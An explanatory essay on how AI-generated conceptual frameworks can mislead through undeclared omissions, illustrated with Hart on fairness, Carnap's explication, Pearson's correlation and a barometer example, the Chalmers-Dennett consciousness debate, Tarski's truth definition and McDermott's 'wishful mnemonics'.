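# Persuasive but mistaken conceptual frameworks produced by AI systems

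## What it means for a conceptual framework to be mistaken

A conceptual framework is a set of definitions or distinctions, or a decomposition (a division of one question into smaller ones), that someone offers as the right way to think about a question. Philosophers, scientists and lawyers write frameworks for questions that are muddled as well as unanswered, such as what counts as a planet, what makes a law just, or when evidence supports a theory. People now ask AI systems for frameworks too. A language model can produce a clean definition or a formal model in seconds, and the result can be persuasive but mistaken because it leaves out whatever made the question difficult.

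Mistakes in a conceptual framework differ from factual errors. Eris, an icy body in the outer solar system, is more massive than Pluto, and anyone who doubts this can measure again. But whether Eris is a tenth planet depends on how "planet" is defined. Mark Pinder (2018) recounts in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* that the everyday idea of a planet had no accepted definition, so astronomers wrote a new one, which excludes both Eris and Pluto. No measurement could show their definition to be false, but an astronomer can still object that it is a bad one, for example because it groups the objects in a way that helps nobody who studies them.

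A conceptual framework fails when people who reason with it cannot deal with the feature that made the question difficult and that an adequate answer must account for. It can fail in this way without containing a false sentence.

### Deconfusion

AI safety researchers call what a good framework does "deconfusion". In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) described this as the aim of the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. Deconfusion means getting to the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". It makes a question clear enough to reason about but does not answer it.

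His example is infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which would give 8 = 0. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and other later mathematicians had developed.

Those concepts help resolve the puzzle. Cantor compared the sizes of collections by pairing off their members. If we add eight new objects to the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, we can pair the new objects with the numbers 0 to 7, and each old number n with n + 8. Nothing is left over on either side, so the enlarged collection is the same size as the original. The child's second step was invalid because subtraction has no single result here. Taking away all the whole numbers from the original collection leaves nothing,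 but taking away only those from 8 upward, which is just as large a collection, leaves eight.

An adult might instead tell the child that infinity isn't a number, so you can't do arithmetic with it. This reply also stops the nonsense, and the adult could defend all of it. But a child who accepts it still can't say whether adding eight objects makes an infinite collection bigger, which is what the child wanted to know.

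MIRI wanted deconfusion because it expected smarter-than-human AI to be dangerous, and Soares thought researchers' concepts of "optimization" and of "aiming" an AI at a task were too confused to support safe design. He admitted that, if pressed to explain either word, he would have to be careful to avoid talking nonsense. He also thought the work was urgent, and wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual type of mathematician. Urgency and a shortage of people are obvious reasons to seek help from AI, and some AI safety researchers are accordingly trying to make language models better at conceptual reasoning, which means reasoning about questions that have no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for reaching one. They hope to have AI assistants for conceptual safety research sooner than general progress in AI would provide them.

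Soares observed that deconfusion can pass from one person to another, so that a teenager can learn from a book what took its author years to work out. A mistaken framework can spread the same way. Soares also conceded that readers had to judge MIRI's own progress mostly by abstract argument, with little practical demonstration.

### A definition that is hard to deny

Suppose someone asks a language model what fairness is, and the model replies that fairness is treating like cases alike. The answer is clear, and few people would deny it. In *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) agreed that this precept is central to justice. But he argued that any group of people will be alike in some respects and different in others, so the precept "must remain an empty form" until somebody settles which respects matter. For example, a court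 does no injustice by punishing red-haired murderers just as it punishes others, but it does if it refuses to treat the insane differently from the sane. The precept alone can't distinguish these cases, since red-haired and insane defendants both differ from other defendants in some way.

The precept that like cases should be treated alike gives the least guidance where people disagree most. In one of Hart's examples, critics object that a law barring people from public parks because of their colour treats like cases differently. Hart noted that defenders of such laws often reply that the excluded group lacks some essential human attribute, so the cases are not alike. Both sides can accept the precept and still disagree about whether the law violates it.

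An adequacy condition helps here. It is a case or fact that any acceptable answer must get right, and we state it before judging the answer. A reasonable condition for an account of fairness is that someone can use the account to conclude that the park law is unfair and explain why. The precept does not meet this condition unless we also specify which differences matter.

Hart also described a legal system in which nobody can obtain damages for wanton physical harm. Such a system would be unjust even though it treats everyone alike, so it looks like a counterexample, a case that the definition classifies wrongly. Hart, however, thought he could trace an indirect connection back to the precept. A reader looking for counterexamples might well find the damages case but could miss the definition's emptiness, because cases that the definition leaves undecided don't show up as counterexamples.

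Able people produce frameworks with central gaps like this, and those frameworks can still be informative. In *Persistent Questions*, another chapter of the book, Hart discusses lawyers who claimed that law is just what officials do or what courts will do. The natural objection is that it takes a law to make an official or a court. Yet Hart believed that such statements had helped people understand law better in their time, and he compared them to "great exaggerations of some truths".

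### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

If a vague concept causes trouble, one remedy is to replace it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of the task from 1950: "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". He judged a replacement by four criteria, all of them matters of degree:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one.
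- Exactness: explicit rules govern the new concept and connect it with a system of other concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept helps people to state general laws or theorems.
- Simplicity: among candidates that do equally well on the other criteria, the simplest wins.

Carnap gives the example of replacing "warmer", as people judge it by touch, with temperature. What feels warmer usually has the higher temperature. Thermometers supply exact rules, and physicists use temperature in the gas laws, which are simple.

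Carnap's similarity requirement permits considerable differences between the old and new concepts, as *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on him, explains. Biologists, for example, were free to stop counting whales as fish because the change served biology. On this view, replacements can be better or worse for a given purpose, but none is the correct one.

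A framework can still be mistaken, because people can decide some cases in advance. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2016) discusses the hardness of minerals, where any replacement concept that makes diamonds soft has failed. Counting diamonds as hard is an adequacy condition. Several concepts of hardness may meet it, so two frameworks can conflict without either being mistaken. Brun (2026) examines how one task of explication can have more than one solution.

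The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1963 that a replacement can do well on Carnap's criteria and still be no help to the person who asked. To offer scientific definitions to someone puzzled by an everyday concept, he wrote, is "to change the subject", much as it would be to offer a physiology textbook to a man who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder reconstructs the objection with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. The plate can't be both warm and cold, and there is no reason to say that only one of the two people is wrong, so it seems that the plate can be neither. If we replace warm and cold with temperature, the argument no longer works, because the plate has one temperature whatever Jessica and Luke feel. But this substitution doesn't explain why the original argument looked sound. Strawson required a solution both to restore the balance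 among our concepts and to diagnose what upset it.

Carnap answered by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome (an instrument for cutting very thin slices) of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Patrick Maher, a philosopher whom Pinder quotes, pointed out that the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife. Maher seems right, and his point also shows where Strawson's objection no longer applies. An astronomer who wants to classify objects loses nothing when the old concept of a planet is replaced, but somebody who wants to know how one plate can feel both warm and cold can no longer ask that question once temperature replaces "warm". Pinder adds that this problem arises only when the new concept fully replaces the old one. If people keep using "warm" alongside temperature, they can still ask their original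 question.

### When leaving something out is an error

Every framework leaves something out, so omission alone is not a fault. A physicist might define temperature as what a thermometer reads and say that this sets aside how hot or cold things feel. Because the simplification is declared, readers know what is missing and can look for it elsewhere. Strawson asked for something close to this when he wrote that the ways in which a new concept departs from the old one "must be plainly shown".

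Sometimes it is right to drop part of a question. Carnap held that many philosophical problems come from the imprecision of ordinary language, and that they rightly disappear once someone states them exactly. Anyone who says this about a particular problem needs to argue for it, and Carnap's work on confirmation, the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, provides an example. The philosopher Carl Hempel had found in 1945 that apparently harmless assumptions about confirmation lead to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other.

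One short argument for that result starts with any evidence E and any unrelated hypothesis H. E supports the combined statement "E and H" because it establishes one of the statement's two parts. Whatever supports a combined statement supports each of its parts, so E supports H.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Carnap countered such reasoning by separating two meanings of "confirms". E may make H probable, so that P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold. Or E may make H more probable than it was, so that P(H | E) > P(H). Let E be rain tomorrow, with a probability of 0.3, and let H be a fair coin landing heads, with a probability of 0.5. The probability of "rain and heads" is 0.15 and rises to 0.5 if it rains, so E confirms "rain and heads" in the second sense. The probability of heads stays at 0.5. The step from E to "E and H" is sound only if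 "confirms" means raising a probability, while the step from "E and H" to H is sound only if it means making a probability high.

Rejecting part of the question is justified here, because "Does E confirm H?" was confused when treated as having a single meaning. Carnap's distinction also explains why the absurd argument looked sound, which is the diagnosis Strawson asked for.

An omission is undeclared when the writer neither announces the gap nor argues that the missing part was confused. "Fairness is treating like cases alike" is an undeclared omission when someone offers it as the whole answer. Hart wrote nearly the same words without error, because he went on to say what they leave open. When the omission is undeclared, the reader has no way of knowing about the gap, and a reader who no longer feels confused will seldom look for it. Only an undeclared omission makes a framework mistaken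 in the sense that matters here, and it requires no intention to mislead.

The boundaries are not always clear. For example, philosophers still dispute how much of Strawson's puzzlement Carnap was entitled to dismiss. But readers can at least challenge a bad argument for dropping part of a question, because the argument is stated.

Undeclared omissions take three forms, all of which can be illustrated with fairness. In one, the writer answers an easier question. Hart remarked that some famous thinkers had identified justice with conformity to law. Under their view, we can judge whether a law barring some people from a park was applied impartially, to everyone who broke it and nobody else, but not whether the law itself is just, which is what a person shut out of the park would ask.

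In another, the writer uses a placeholder, a term that names the difficulty without analysing it. "Treat relevantly similar cases alike" is no more help with the park law than the shorter precept, though it reads like an improvement, because the whole dispute is about which similarities are relevant.

The remaining way a framework can be mistaken is by making an assumption that excludes the hard case. For example, a formal model of fairness might assume that all parties agree on which characteristics matter, then derive theorems about equal treatment. The theorems may all be correct, but they don't apply to people who disagree about which characteristics matter.

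## Definitions that answer an easier question

A writer who answers an easier question than the one asked usually gets there in four steps:

1. Someone asks a hard question.
2. The writer defines a related question that people can settle by measuring or calculating.
3. The writer answers the related question, often correctly.
4. The writer reports the answer under the name of the original question.

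Scientists rightly do the first three all the time. Physicists who measured temperature instead of felt warmth did no harm as long as they called the result temperature. The problem arises in the reporting, because a reader who asked about causes and receives a number labelled "causation" has no obvious reason to suspect that it measures something else.

### Causation as a limit of correlation

The English statistician Karl Pearson treated causation in this way, replacing it with correlation, the degree to which two quantities vary together. A correlation coefficient of 0 means they show no tendency to vary together, and a coefficient of 1 means they do so perfectly.

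Pearson's biography *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* includes a chapter, *Correlation and the Application of Statistics to the Problems of Heredity*, that describes how the idea of correlation arose from the Victorian scientist's study of inheritance. A father's height influences his son's but does not fix it, because the son also inherits from his mother and earlier ancestors, and much happens to him as he grows. Nobody could isolate and measure all these causes as a physicist would. Galton wondered whether mathematics had to exclude every case in which A is only one of the causes of B. In Pearson's telling, he answered no: "we must endeavour to find a quantitative measure of this degree of partial causation".

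Correlation measures how closely A and B vary together. This is related to the hard question of how much A contributes to B, but doesn't settle it. Pearson nevertheless called what correlation measures "partial causation".

Pearson then extended the idea to physics. He argued that even with perfect instruments, no two experiments would give exactly the same number, because no experimenter can include all the minor causes. Physicists who speak of a cause therefore assume a limit that nature never reaches. He saw the universe as a system of quantities "approaching but by no means reaching perfect correlation, i.e. absolute causality". Physics, biology and economics differed only in how strong their correlations were.

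Pearson had already taken this view in the preface to the third edition of his book on scientific method, *The Grammar of Science* (1911). He wrote that science had given up matter and force as fundamental principles, and suggested that cause and effect was another fetish of the same kind. He asked whether it was anything more than a conceptual limit with no basis in perception, useful only as a statistical approximation.

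There are good arguments for replacing causation with correlation. March's introduction connects Pearson with the philosopher David Hume, who held that no inner necessity ties a cause to its effect. If Hume was right, and if the same circumstances never recur exactly, a scientist can observe only how closely changes in one thing agree with changes in another, which is what correlation measures. Correlation also let researchers in medicine, psychology and sociology work quantitatively on problems that the physicist's idea of a cause could not handle. It would score well on Carnap's criteria for replacing a concept, since it is exact, simple and fruitful.

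Pearson wrote openly that correlation was to replace causation, and he argued against the idea that a cause necessitates its effect. But that argument doesn't address the fact that people who know a cause can often use it to change the effect.

### The barometer

A barometer measures air pressure, which tends to fall before a storm. Suppose someone keeps a record for 100 days and the needle follows the pressure exactly.

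| | Storm follows | No storm | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needle low | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Needle not low | 3 | 67 | 70 |
| All days | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The chance of a storm on any given day is 0.3. Given a low needle it is 27/30, or 0.9, and given a needle that isn't low it is 3/70, or about 0.04. For a table like this the correlation coefficient is

(27 × 67 − 3 × 3) / √(30 × 70 × 30 × 70) = 1800 / 2100 ≈ 0.86.

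By Pearson's standard the needle comes close to being an absolute cause of storms.

Suppose the owner then opens the case and forces the needle low every day for another 100 days with similar weather. Storms still come on 30 of them, so the chance of a storm with the needle forced low is 0.3. Anyone who had read 0.9 as the needle's influence on the weather would have expected 90 storms. Forcing the needle high would also leave about 30 storms, though someone making the same mistake would expect only four.

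The needle and the air pressure are an even stronger counterexample to the definition. They are low on the same 30 days, so their correlation is perfect, which Pearson equated with absolute causality. The pressure moves the needle, but pushing the needle doesn't change the pressure. A correlation coefficient is the same whichever quantity comes first, so it doesn't show which is the cause.

A defender of Pearson could add that a cause must come before its effect. This doesn't help with the storms, because the needle falls before they arrive. A better defence is that we have used the wrong data. If the owner tosses a coin each morning and sets the needle low for heads and high for tails, the correlation between needle and storms will be close to zero, which correctly indicates that the needle doesn't cause storms. Randomised experiments work on this principle. But to explain why these data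 are the right ones, the defender has to say that somebody set the needle without regard to the weather. The repaired definition therefore depends on the idea of acting on a cause, which Pearson's definition left out.

The original definition is fine for forecasting. A sailor deciding whether to leave harbour needs the 0.9 and can ignore where it comes from. The definition is inadequate for people who want to act on the supposed cause, as doctors and governments usually do. A head teacher might ask a language model how much a voluntary tutoring programme raises marks, and the model might define the effect as the difference in average marks between pupils who attended and pupils who did not. The model may subtract correctly, but if the keener pupils signed up, she can't use the result to predict what would happen if she sent everyone.

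### What Wright and Pearl added

The American geneticist Sewall Wright proposed a remedy in 1921. He pointed out that a correlation gives only the combined result of all the paths of influence between two quantities, and he wanted to measure each path separately.

Wright called his procedure the method of path coefficients, and researchers now usually call it path analysis. A researcher draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Each arrow has a path coefficient, a number that measures how strongly the effect responds to that cause when the other causes stay fixed. In a simple diagram, the researcher can calculate the correlation between two quantities by multiplying the coefficients along each path that connects them and adding the products.

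For the barometer, one arrow runs from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storms. The first has a coefficient of 1, because the needle follows the pressure exactly, and the second has a coefficient of 0.86. The only path between needle and storms runs through the pressure, so the predicted correlation is 1 × 0.86 = 0.86, as observed. No arrow leads from the needle to the storms, so moving the needle does not affect the storms.

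In a rival diagram, pressure could affect storms only through the needle, with an arrow of 1 from pressure to needle and one of 0.86 from needle to storms. This diagram predicts all the same correlations, so we have to use our knowledge of how a barometer works, rather than the 100 days of records, to tell which diagram is right.

Wright accepted this. His method combined correlations with what the researcher already knew about the causes. Where the causes were uncertain, researchers could use it to work out what followed from a particular hypothesis. Wright published *The Theory of Path Coefficients a Reply to Niles's Criticism* in 1923 and restated the theory in *The Method of Path Coefficients* (1934), partly because people had misunderstood its purpose. Denis and Legerski, in *Causal modeling and the origins of path analysis*, report that the method provoked great controversy, much of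 it over Wright's claim that researchers could use it where they could assume causality among the variables.

Researchers using path analysis can also answer an easier question than the one they set out to answer. Checking whether a diagram fits the data is easier than checking whether its arrows are correct, and a careless researcher can report a good fit as a discovery about causes. Columbia Public Health's *Path Analysis*, a guide to the method, warns that a model may fit the data without validating the causal hypothesis drawn in it.

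The computer scientist Judea Pearl later gave acting on a cause a notation of its own. In his account, P(storm | needle low) is the chance of a storm on days when somebody finds the needle low, and P(storm | do(needle low)) is the chance if somebody sets it low. To calculate the chance after an intervention, we delete every arrow that points to the needle, because the pressure no longer controls it, and leave the rest of the diagram alone. In the correct diagram, storms then depend on the pressure just as before. The pressure is low on 30 days in 100, so

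P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.9 × 0.3 + (3/70) × 0.7 = 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.3.

In the rival diagram, storms depend only on the needle, so holding it low gives a 0.9 probability of a storm. Both diagrams fit every observed correlation, but they predict different results when someone forces the needle. Forcing it for a few weeks would show which diagram is right.

Wright and Pearl restored a way to ask what an action would do. Neither tells a follower of Hume what a causal arrow ultimately consists in, so Pearson's doubts about necessity remain.

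Scholars disagree about how much harm Pearson's definition did. According to *Wright's path analysis*, a study of causal inference in the early twentieth century, a 2018 book by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie suggests that Galton and Pearson's invention of correlation expelled causality from statistics. The study denies that Pearson's followers were mainly responsible for the slow progress of causal inference. A definition that drops the hard part of a question can still supply a tool for studying it. Correlation coefficients, for example, are essential to path analysis, so Wright could not have devised the method without them.

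### Consciousness and the bait-and-switch

Everyone agrees that moving a barometer's needle by hand won't cause a storm, so it's easy to see what Pearson's definition omits. Philosophers of mind have no comparable case on which they all agree.

The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995) that the word "consciousness" is ambiguous. People use it for several abilities, such as reacting to stimuli, focusing attention, reporting one's own mental states and controlling one's behaviour deliberately. Chalmers called the problems of explaining these abilities "easy", although he thought the details might take a century or two. These problems concern functions, by which he meant any causal role in producing behaviour, and a scientist explains a function by specifying a mechanism that performs it. The "hard" problem is to explain why any of this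 comes with experience, such as the look of red or the smell of mothballs.

Chalmers complained that papers on consciousness often begin with the mystery of subjective experience and then present a theory of something else, such as how people report their mental states. The writer then concludes that consciousness is tractable after all, and the reader feels like "the victim of a bait-and-switch". People make a similar substitution when they treat correlation as causation.

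One of Chalmers's examples is the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. Baars held that the brain contains many specialised processors that work unconsciously, and that we are conscious of whatever occupies a shared workspace that all the processors can read. Chalmers allowed that this might explain how information becomes widely available and how people can report it, but he found nothing in the theory to explain why that information should be experienced. He made a similar objection to Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who had proposed that oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cortex are the basis of consciousness. The oscillations might bind information about an object's colour and shape together, but that would not explain why binding comes with experience.

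Chalmers objected to theorists who claim to explain experience in full but pass quickly over the step from information processing to experience. He considered work that openly addresses an easier question worthwhile. Koch, for example, said in a 1992 interview that he wanted to set aside subjective feelings, which might have no scientific solution, and study easier things such as visual awareness.

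To show that functional theories of consciousness omit something, Chalmers compared consciousness with genes. Someone might accept that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information but complain that nobody has explained how it is a gene. That person has misunderstood the word, because being a gene means doing that job. According to Chalmers, someone who accepts an account of how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information can still complain, without any such misunderstanding, that nobody has explained how the information is experienced.

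### Dennett's vitalist

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1996), in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, replied that the theories had not left anything out. He thought the division into easy and hard problems was itself the misleading framework, "a major misdirector of attention, an illusion-generator".

Dennett's best-known argument is about vitalism, the view that living things contain a vital element beyond their physical workings. He imagined a vitalist who tells molecular biologists that reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair are the easy problems of life, and that the really hard problem is life itself. The vitalist claims he can imagine a thing that does all of this and yet is not alive, and he too complains of a bait-and-switch. Dennett answers that the vitalist cannot imagine such a thing, and that someone who has explained all those functions has explained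 life. Chalmers agrees that this vitalist would be confused. Chalmers therefore needs to give a reason to think that his own further question is any better, and Dennett found that he only repeated the claim in different words.

Dennett also argued that setting a hard part aside can damage the rest of the work. He invented a neuroscientist named Crock, who studies vision but postpones the question of how the brain analyses and understands what the eyes take in. That analysis starts on the retina, but according to Dennett, brain scientists once made the mistake of treating vision as the delivery of a picture to a screen somewhere in the brain, where the understanding could then begin. A scientist who leaves the analysis until later misdescribes how vision works and creates a "hard problem" of perception that disappears once the piecemeal work is done.

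He also considered what impressed him about his own consciousness, including his sinking feelings of foreboding, his inability to keep more than a few things in mind, and the way the memory of a loved one's death could move him to tears. He took all of these to be functions, or dispositions to perform them. He wrote that without them, all that remains is some people's odd conviction that there is a further quality, one with no power to delight or annoy us or to remind us of anything.

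### Chalmers's answer

Chalmers replied in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997) that with life, only functions needed explaining. Real vitalists asked how a merely physical system could reproduce itself or adapt to its surroundings, not why life accompanied reproduction and adaptation. Chalmers remarked that it was no accident that Dennett had to imagine a vitalist who asked the second question. With consciousness, people set out to explain experience itself, among other things.

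He treated heat the same way. If the physical theory of heat seems to leave anything out, it is the sensation of hotness, which physicists reasonably leave for a theory of consciousness to explain. A theorist of consciousness has to explain such sensations, because the theory is about subjective experience.

The history seems to favour Chalmers, but Dennett's argument requires only that someone like his vitalist could exist, a person who sincerely sees a further question where there is none. If that is possible, we can't conclude that there is a further question about experience just because one seems intelligible. Chalmers can reply that the possibility of a mistake isn't evidence that anyone has made it, and that Dennett still has to show that the functions are all there is to explain.

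Chalmers and Dennett reported different things from introspection. Chalmers thought Dennett's list left out the most obvious items, such as the experience of emotion and the visual field itself. He also questioned the inference from subtraction, using an analogy from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. A colour has hue, saturation and brightness. Perhaps nothing significant is left if we subtract the hue, but it doesn't follow that colour is nothing but hue. Similarly, experience might need functions without consisting of them.

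Dennett also objected to Chalmers's proposal to treat experience as a fundamental feature of the world, like mass or charge. He said that physicists have independent evidence for their fundamental features, whereas Chalmers's only evidence for experience was his belief in it. By the same reasoning, Dennett argued, one could add cuteness to physics because some things are plainly cute. Chalmers answered that experience is itself a thing to be explained, not something postulated to explain something else, so demanding independent evidence for it assumes that only functions need explaining.

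Chalmers conceded that critics could complain, with some justice, that his own arguments assume a concept of consciousness distinct from any function. But he thought the burden of proof lay with Dennett. In informal surveys, even at Dennett's own university, large majorities said that something more than functions needs explaining, and Dennett himself had called his position counterintuitive. This suggests that Dennett has more persuading to do, but it is weak evidence that he is wrong, because we would expect the same widespread conviction if his account of the illusion were correct.

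### When the omission is what people dispute

Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, still called the hard problem a chimera, and hoped for a theory of how the brain produces the conviction behind it. In the same year Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, took up the closely related task of explaining why we think consciousness is hard to explain. Both sides can work on this, but success may not settle their disagreement. If someone explained the conviction entirely by functions, Dennett's supporters could say that nothing remained to be explained, while Chalmers's supporters could say that the conviction may still be true.

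Chalmers and Dennett disagree about what a theory of consciousness must explain. Chalmers requires it to explain why functions come with experience. Dennett rejects that requirement because he thinks it rests on a mistake. A critic who applies Chalmers's requirement to a functional theory will always find a gap, but finding it gives Dennett no reason to change his mind. Anyone who accuses a definition of answering an easier question is also claiming that the harder question is real, and that claim needs its own support. In Pearson's case, a barometer is enough to provide it. In the dispute over consciousness, the support consists largely of introspection and judgements about what is conceivable, which the two sides also dispute.

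Chalmers expected researchers to keep producing theories that explain the functions and claim nothing else needs explaining, and theories that try to explain experience too. A theorist who openly argues that nothing else needs explaining may be wrong, but has not left anything out silently. A language model does leave something out silently if, when asked what consciousness is, it presents only the global workspace theory as the answer. Even if Dennett is right, this reply drops part of what many people mean by the question without giving an argument for doing so.

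## Decompositions that move the difficulty into an undefined part

Suppose someone asks how to get rich and receives a plan: find an undervalued company, buy its shares, wait for the price to rise, and sell. The plan addresses the question, and almost anyone could carry out the last three steps. All the difficulty is in the first, because the plan doesn't explain how to tell that a company is undervalued, and most investors don't know how. "Undervalued" is a placeholder, like "relevantly similar" in the account of fairness, but it is easier to overlook because the other steps are sound, and a reader who has checked them may well trust the first step too.

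### Tarski's list of names

In the early 1930s many scientifically minded philosophers distrusted the word "true". They accepted physicalism, the doctrine that physical facts can in principle explain all other facts, and they could not see how physics would explain why some sounds and marks are true. The logician Alfred Tarski then showed how to define truth for certain formal languages without using "true", "refers" or any related word. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote that, thanks to Tarski, he no longer hesitated to speak of truth and falsity.

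A tiny fragment of German is enough to show the method. It has two names, "Frankreich" and "Deutschland", one predicate, "grenzt ans Mittelmeer" (borders the Mediterranean), and words for "not" and "and". Three rules cover all its sentences:

- A name followed by the predicate makes a true sentence if the predicate applies to the thing that the name refers to.
- The negation of a sentence is true if the sentence itself is not true.
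- Two sentences with "and" between them make a true sentence if both are true.

France borders the Mediterranean and Germany doesn't, so "Frankreich grenzt ans Mittelmeer" is true and "Deutschland grenzt ans Mittelmeer" is false. Speakers can keep adding "not" and "and" to make longer sentences, and the rules will determine whether each one is true. But the first rule still contains "refers to" and "applies to". Tarski wanted no such terms, so he eliminated them case by case. In this fragment, a name refers to a thing if the name is "Frankreich" and the thing is France, or if the name is "Deutschland" and the thing is Germany. The predicate applies to a thing if that thing borders the Mediterranean.

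The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Tarski's Theory of Truth* (1972) that this last move achieves nothing. He thought it an important result that the rules explain the truth of whole sentences in terms of "primitive denotation", his term for what names refer to and what simple predicates apply to. But something must make "Deutschland" refer to Germany and not to France, and the list pairs the word with the right country without explaining why.

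Field compared the list to a bad definition of valence, the number chemists use to represent how an element combines with others. Potassium has a valence of +1 and sulphur has a valence of −2, so two atoms of potassium combine with one of sulphur. A chemist of the late nineteenth century could have defined valence by listing every element with its number. The definition would have been correct, but it would not have explained why potassium combines as it does. Scientists explained this early in the twentieth century by tracing valence to the structure of atoms. If all such attempts had failed, they would eventually have had to give up either valence or physicalism, even if they had a list.

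The comparison also shows what Tarski got right. Chemists assign valences to groups of atoms as well as to single elements. Oxygen at −2 and hydrogen at +1 form a group with a valence of −1, which combines one for one with potassium. The rule for working out a group's valence from its parts is real knowledge, and chemists could use it long before they knew what gives an element its valence. Similarly, Tarski's rules for "not" and "and" let us work out whether a compound sentence is true from whether its parts are true, even if we can't yet explain what makes the simplest parts true.

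Defining a term by listing its cases proves very little, as Field showed with witchcraft. If witches cast only a finite number of spells, we could define "cast a spell" by listing every pair of witch and victim. The definition would contain no magical terms, so by Tarski's standard we would have shown that witchcraft is compatible with physicalism.

A list is also useless for questions about cases that are not on it, such as what would have been true if people had used "Germany" to refer to France, or whether one word refers to different things in two languages. Tarski's list contains only the actual pairings in a single language. When speakers coin a new name, somebody has to add it, and the existing entries don't help determine what the new entry should be.

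Tarski wrote that his definitions had "completely solved" the problem of putting semantics, the study of how words relate to things, on a scientific basis. This claim makes the gap an undeclared omission. Field preferred to leave the list out and keep "refers to" as an openly unexplained term. His version looks less finished, but readers can see what remains to be done. He hoped that causal theories would help explain reference. In the one Saul Kripke was then developing, our use of "Cicero" refers to Cicero partly because people have passed the name down to us from those who first used it.

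Field argued that "true" and "refers" need explaining even if they are already clear. Every competent speaker knows that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, but "valence" and "gene" were also perfectly clear long before anyone explained them physically. Their clarity gave scientists a reason to expect an explanation, which they still had to find.

### McDowell's and Soames's replies

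Field assumed that a theory of truth has to connect with the physical facts at the level of single words. John McDowell disagreed in *Physicalism and primitive denotation* (1978). People use whole sentences to say things, so we test a theory of their language by whether the truth conditions it assigns to sentences make sense of what the speakers say and do. On this view, we are justified in saying that "Deutschland" refers to Germany because this helps give the right truth conditions for every sentence containing the word. We need no further account of a link between the name and the country. Chemistry is then a poor comparison, because chemists explain compounds by the properties of atoms, whereas our evidence about words comes from sentences. McDowell also denied that physicalists must translate the concepts we use to interpret one another into the vocabulary of physics.

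Scott Soames replied in *What Is a Theory of Truth?* (1984) that if Tarski's treatment of names has the gap Field describes, so does his treatment of "not" and "and". Nobody has explained in physical terms what makes "nicht" express negation, yet Field kept Tarski's rule for "not" and counted it as part of the real achievement.

Soames held that we can think of a language as an abstract object with its word meanings built in. On this view, "Deutschland" referring to Germany is a fact about German rather than its speakers, just as bishops moving diagonally is a fact about chess rather than its players. If people had used "Germany" to refer to France, they would have been speaking a different language. Which language people speak is a fact about them that needs explaining, but a theory of truth doesn't have to explain it. Field had already rejected this view. He insisted that Tarski was interested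 in languages that mathematicians had been writing for years, and that their words mean what they do because of how people use them.

Both replies may be right about what a theory of truth must explain. But neither McDowell nor Soames thought that Tarski's list explains how a name comes to refer to something. McDowell's view leaves open what makes an interpretation of someone's sentences correct, and Soames's leaves open what makes a population speak one language and not another. So whichever of the three philosophers is right, a language model that presents Tarski's definition as the answer to how words connect with things has left the hard part of that question unanswered.

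### McDermott's meaningless symbols

Tarski filled the gap with correct entries, but in the AI programs of the 1970s, a placeholder often had nothing behind it except an impressive name. The AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked this habit in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) and called such names "wishful mnemonics". According to Ireson-Paine's summary of the paper, programmers were naming things after what they wanted the program to do instead of what it did, and McDermott admitted to doing this himself.

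A program runs the same way whatever its author calls its parts, but the names influence people who read it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes McDermott's criticism of names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" until he proves otherwise, and may mislead many people, most of all himself. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

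*Truly Part of You*, an essay on the same point, gives an example from McDermott's paper. Some programs represented knowledge as a network of linked labels, with, for example, an "is a" link from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. A reader sees a true statement about happiness. If we rename STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the program records that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott said "looks much more dubious". The program loses nothing, because only the reader knew what the English words meant. If this is the only link, the program can answer a question about happiness only by saying that happiness is a G1073.

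One such renaming happened on its own, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's early program, the General Problem Solver, came to be known as "GPS". C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* quotes McDermott's remark that the full name caused "a lot of needless excitement and distraction", although by 1976 "GPS" had become a colourless term for a rather stupid program that solved puzzles.

Wishful names also occur in plans that contain no code. A head teacher might ask a language model to design a tutoring program and receive four steps: read the pupil's answer, diagnose the misconception, choose a suitable exercise, and mark the result. If we rename the second step G0034, the designer has to specify what it does when a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. A designer with a catalogue of common errors can have G0034 look this one up and find that the pupil added the numerators and denominators separately.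 But if the designer can only repeat that G0034 diagnoses misconceptions, the plan is missing the part of the job that a school needs a teacher to do.

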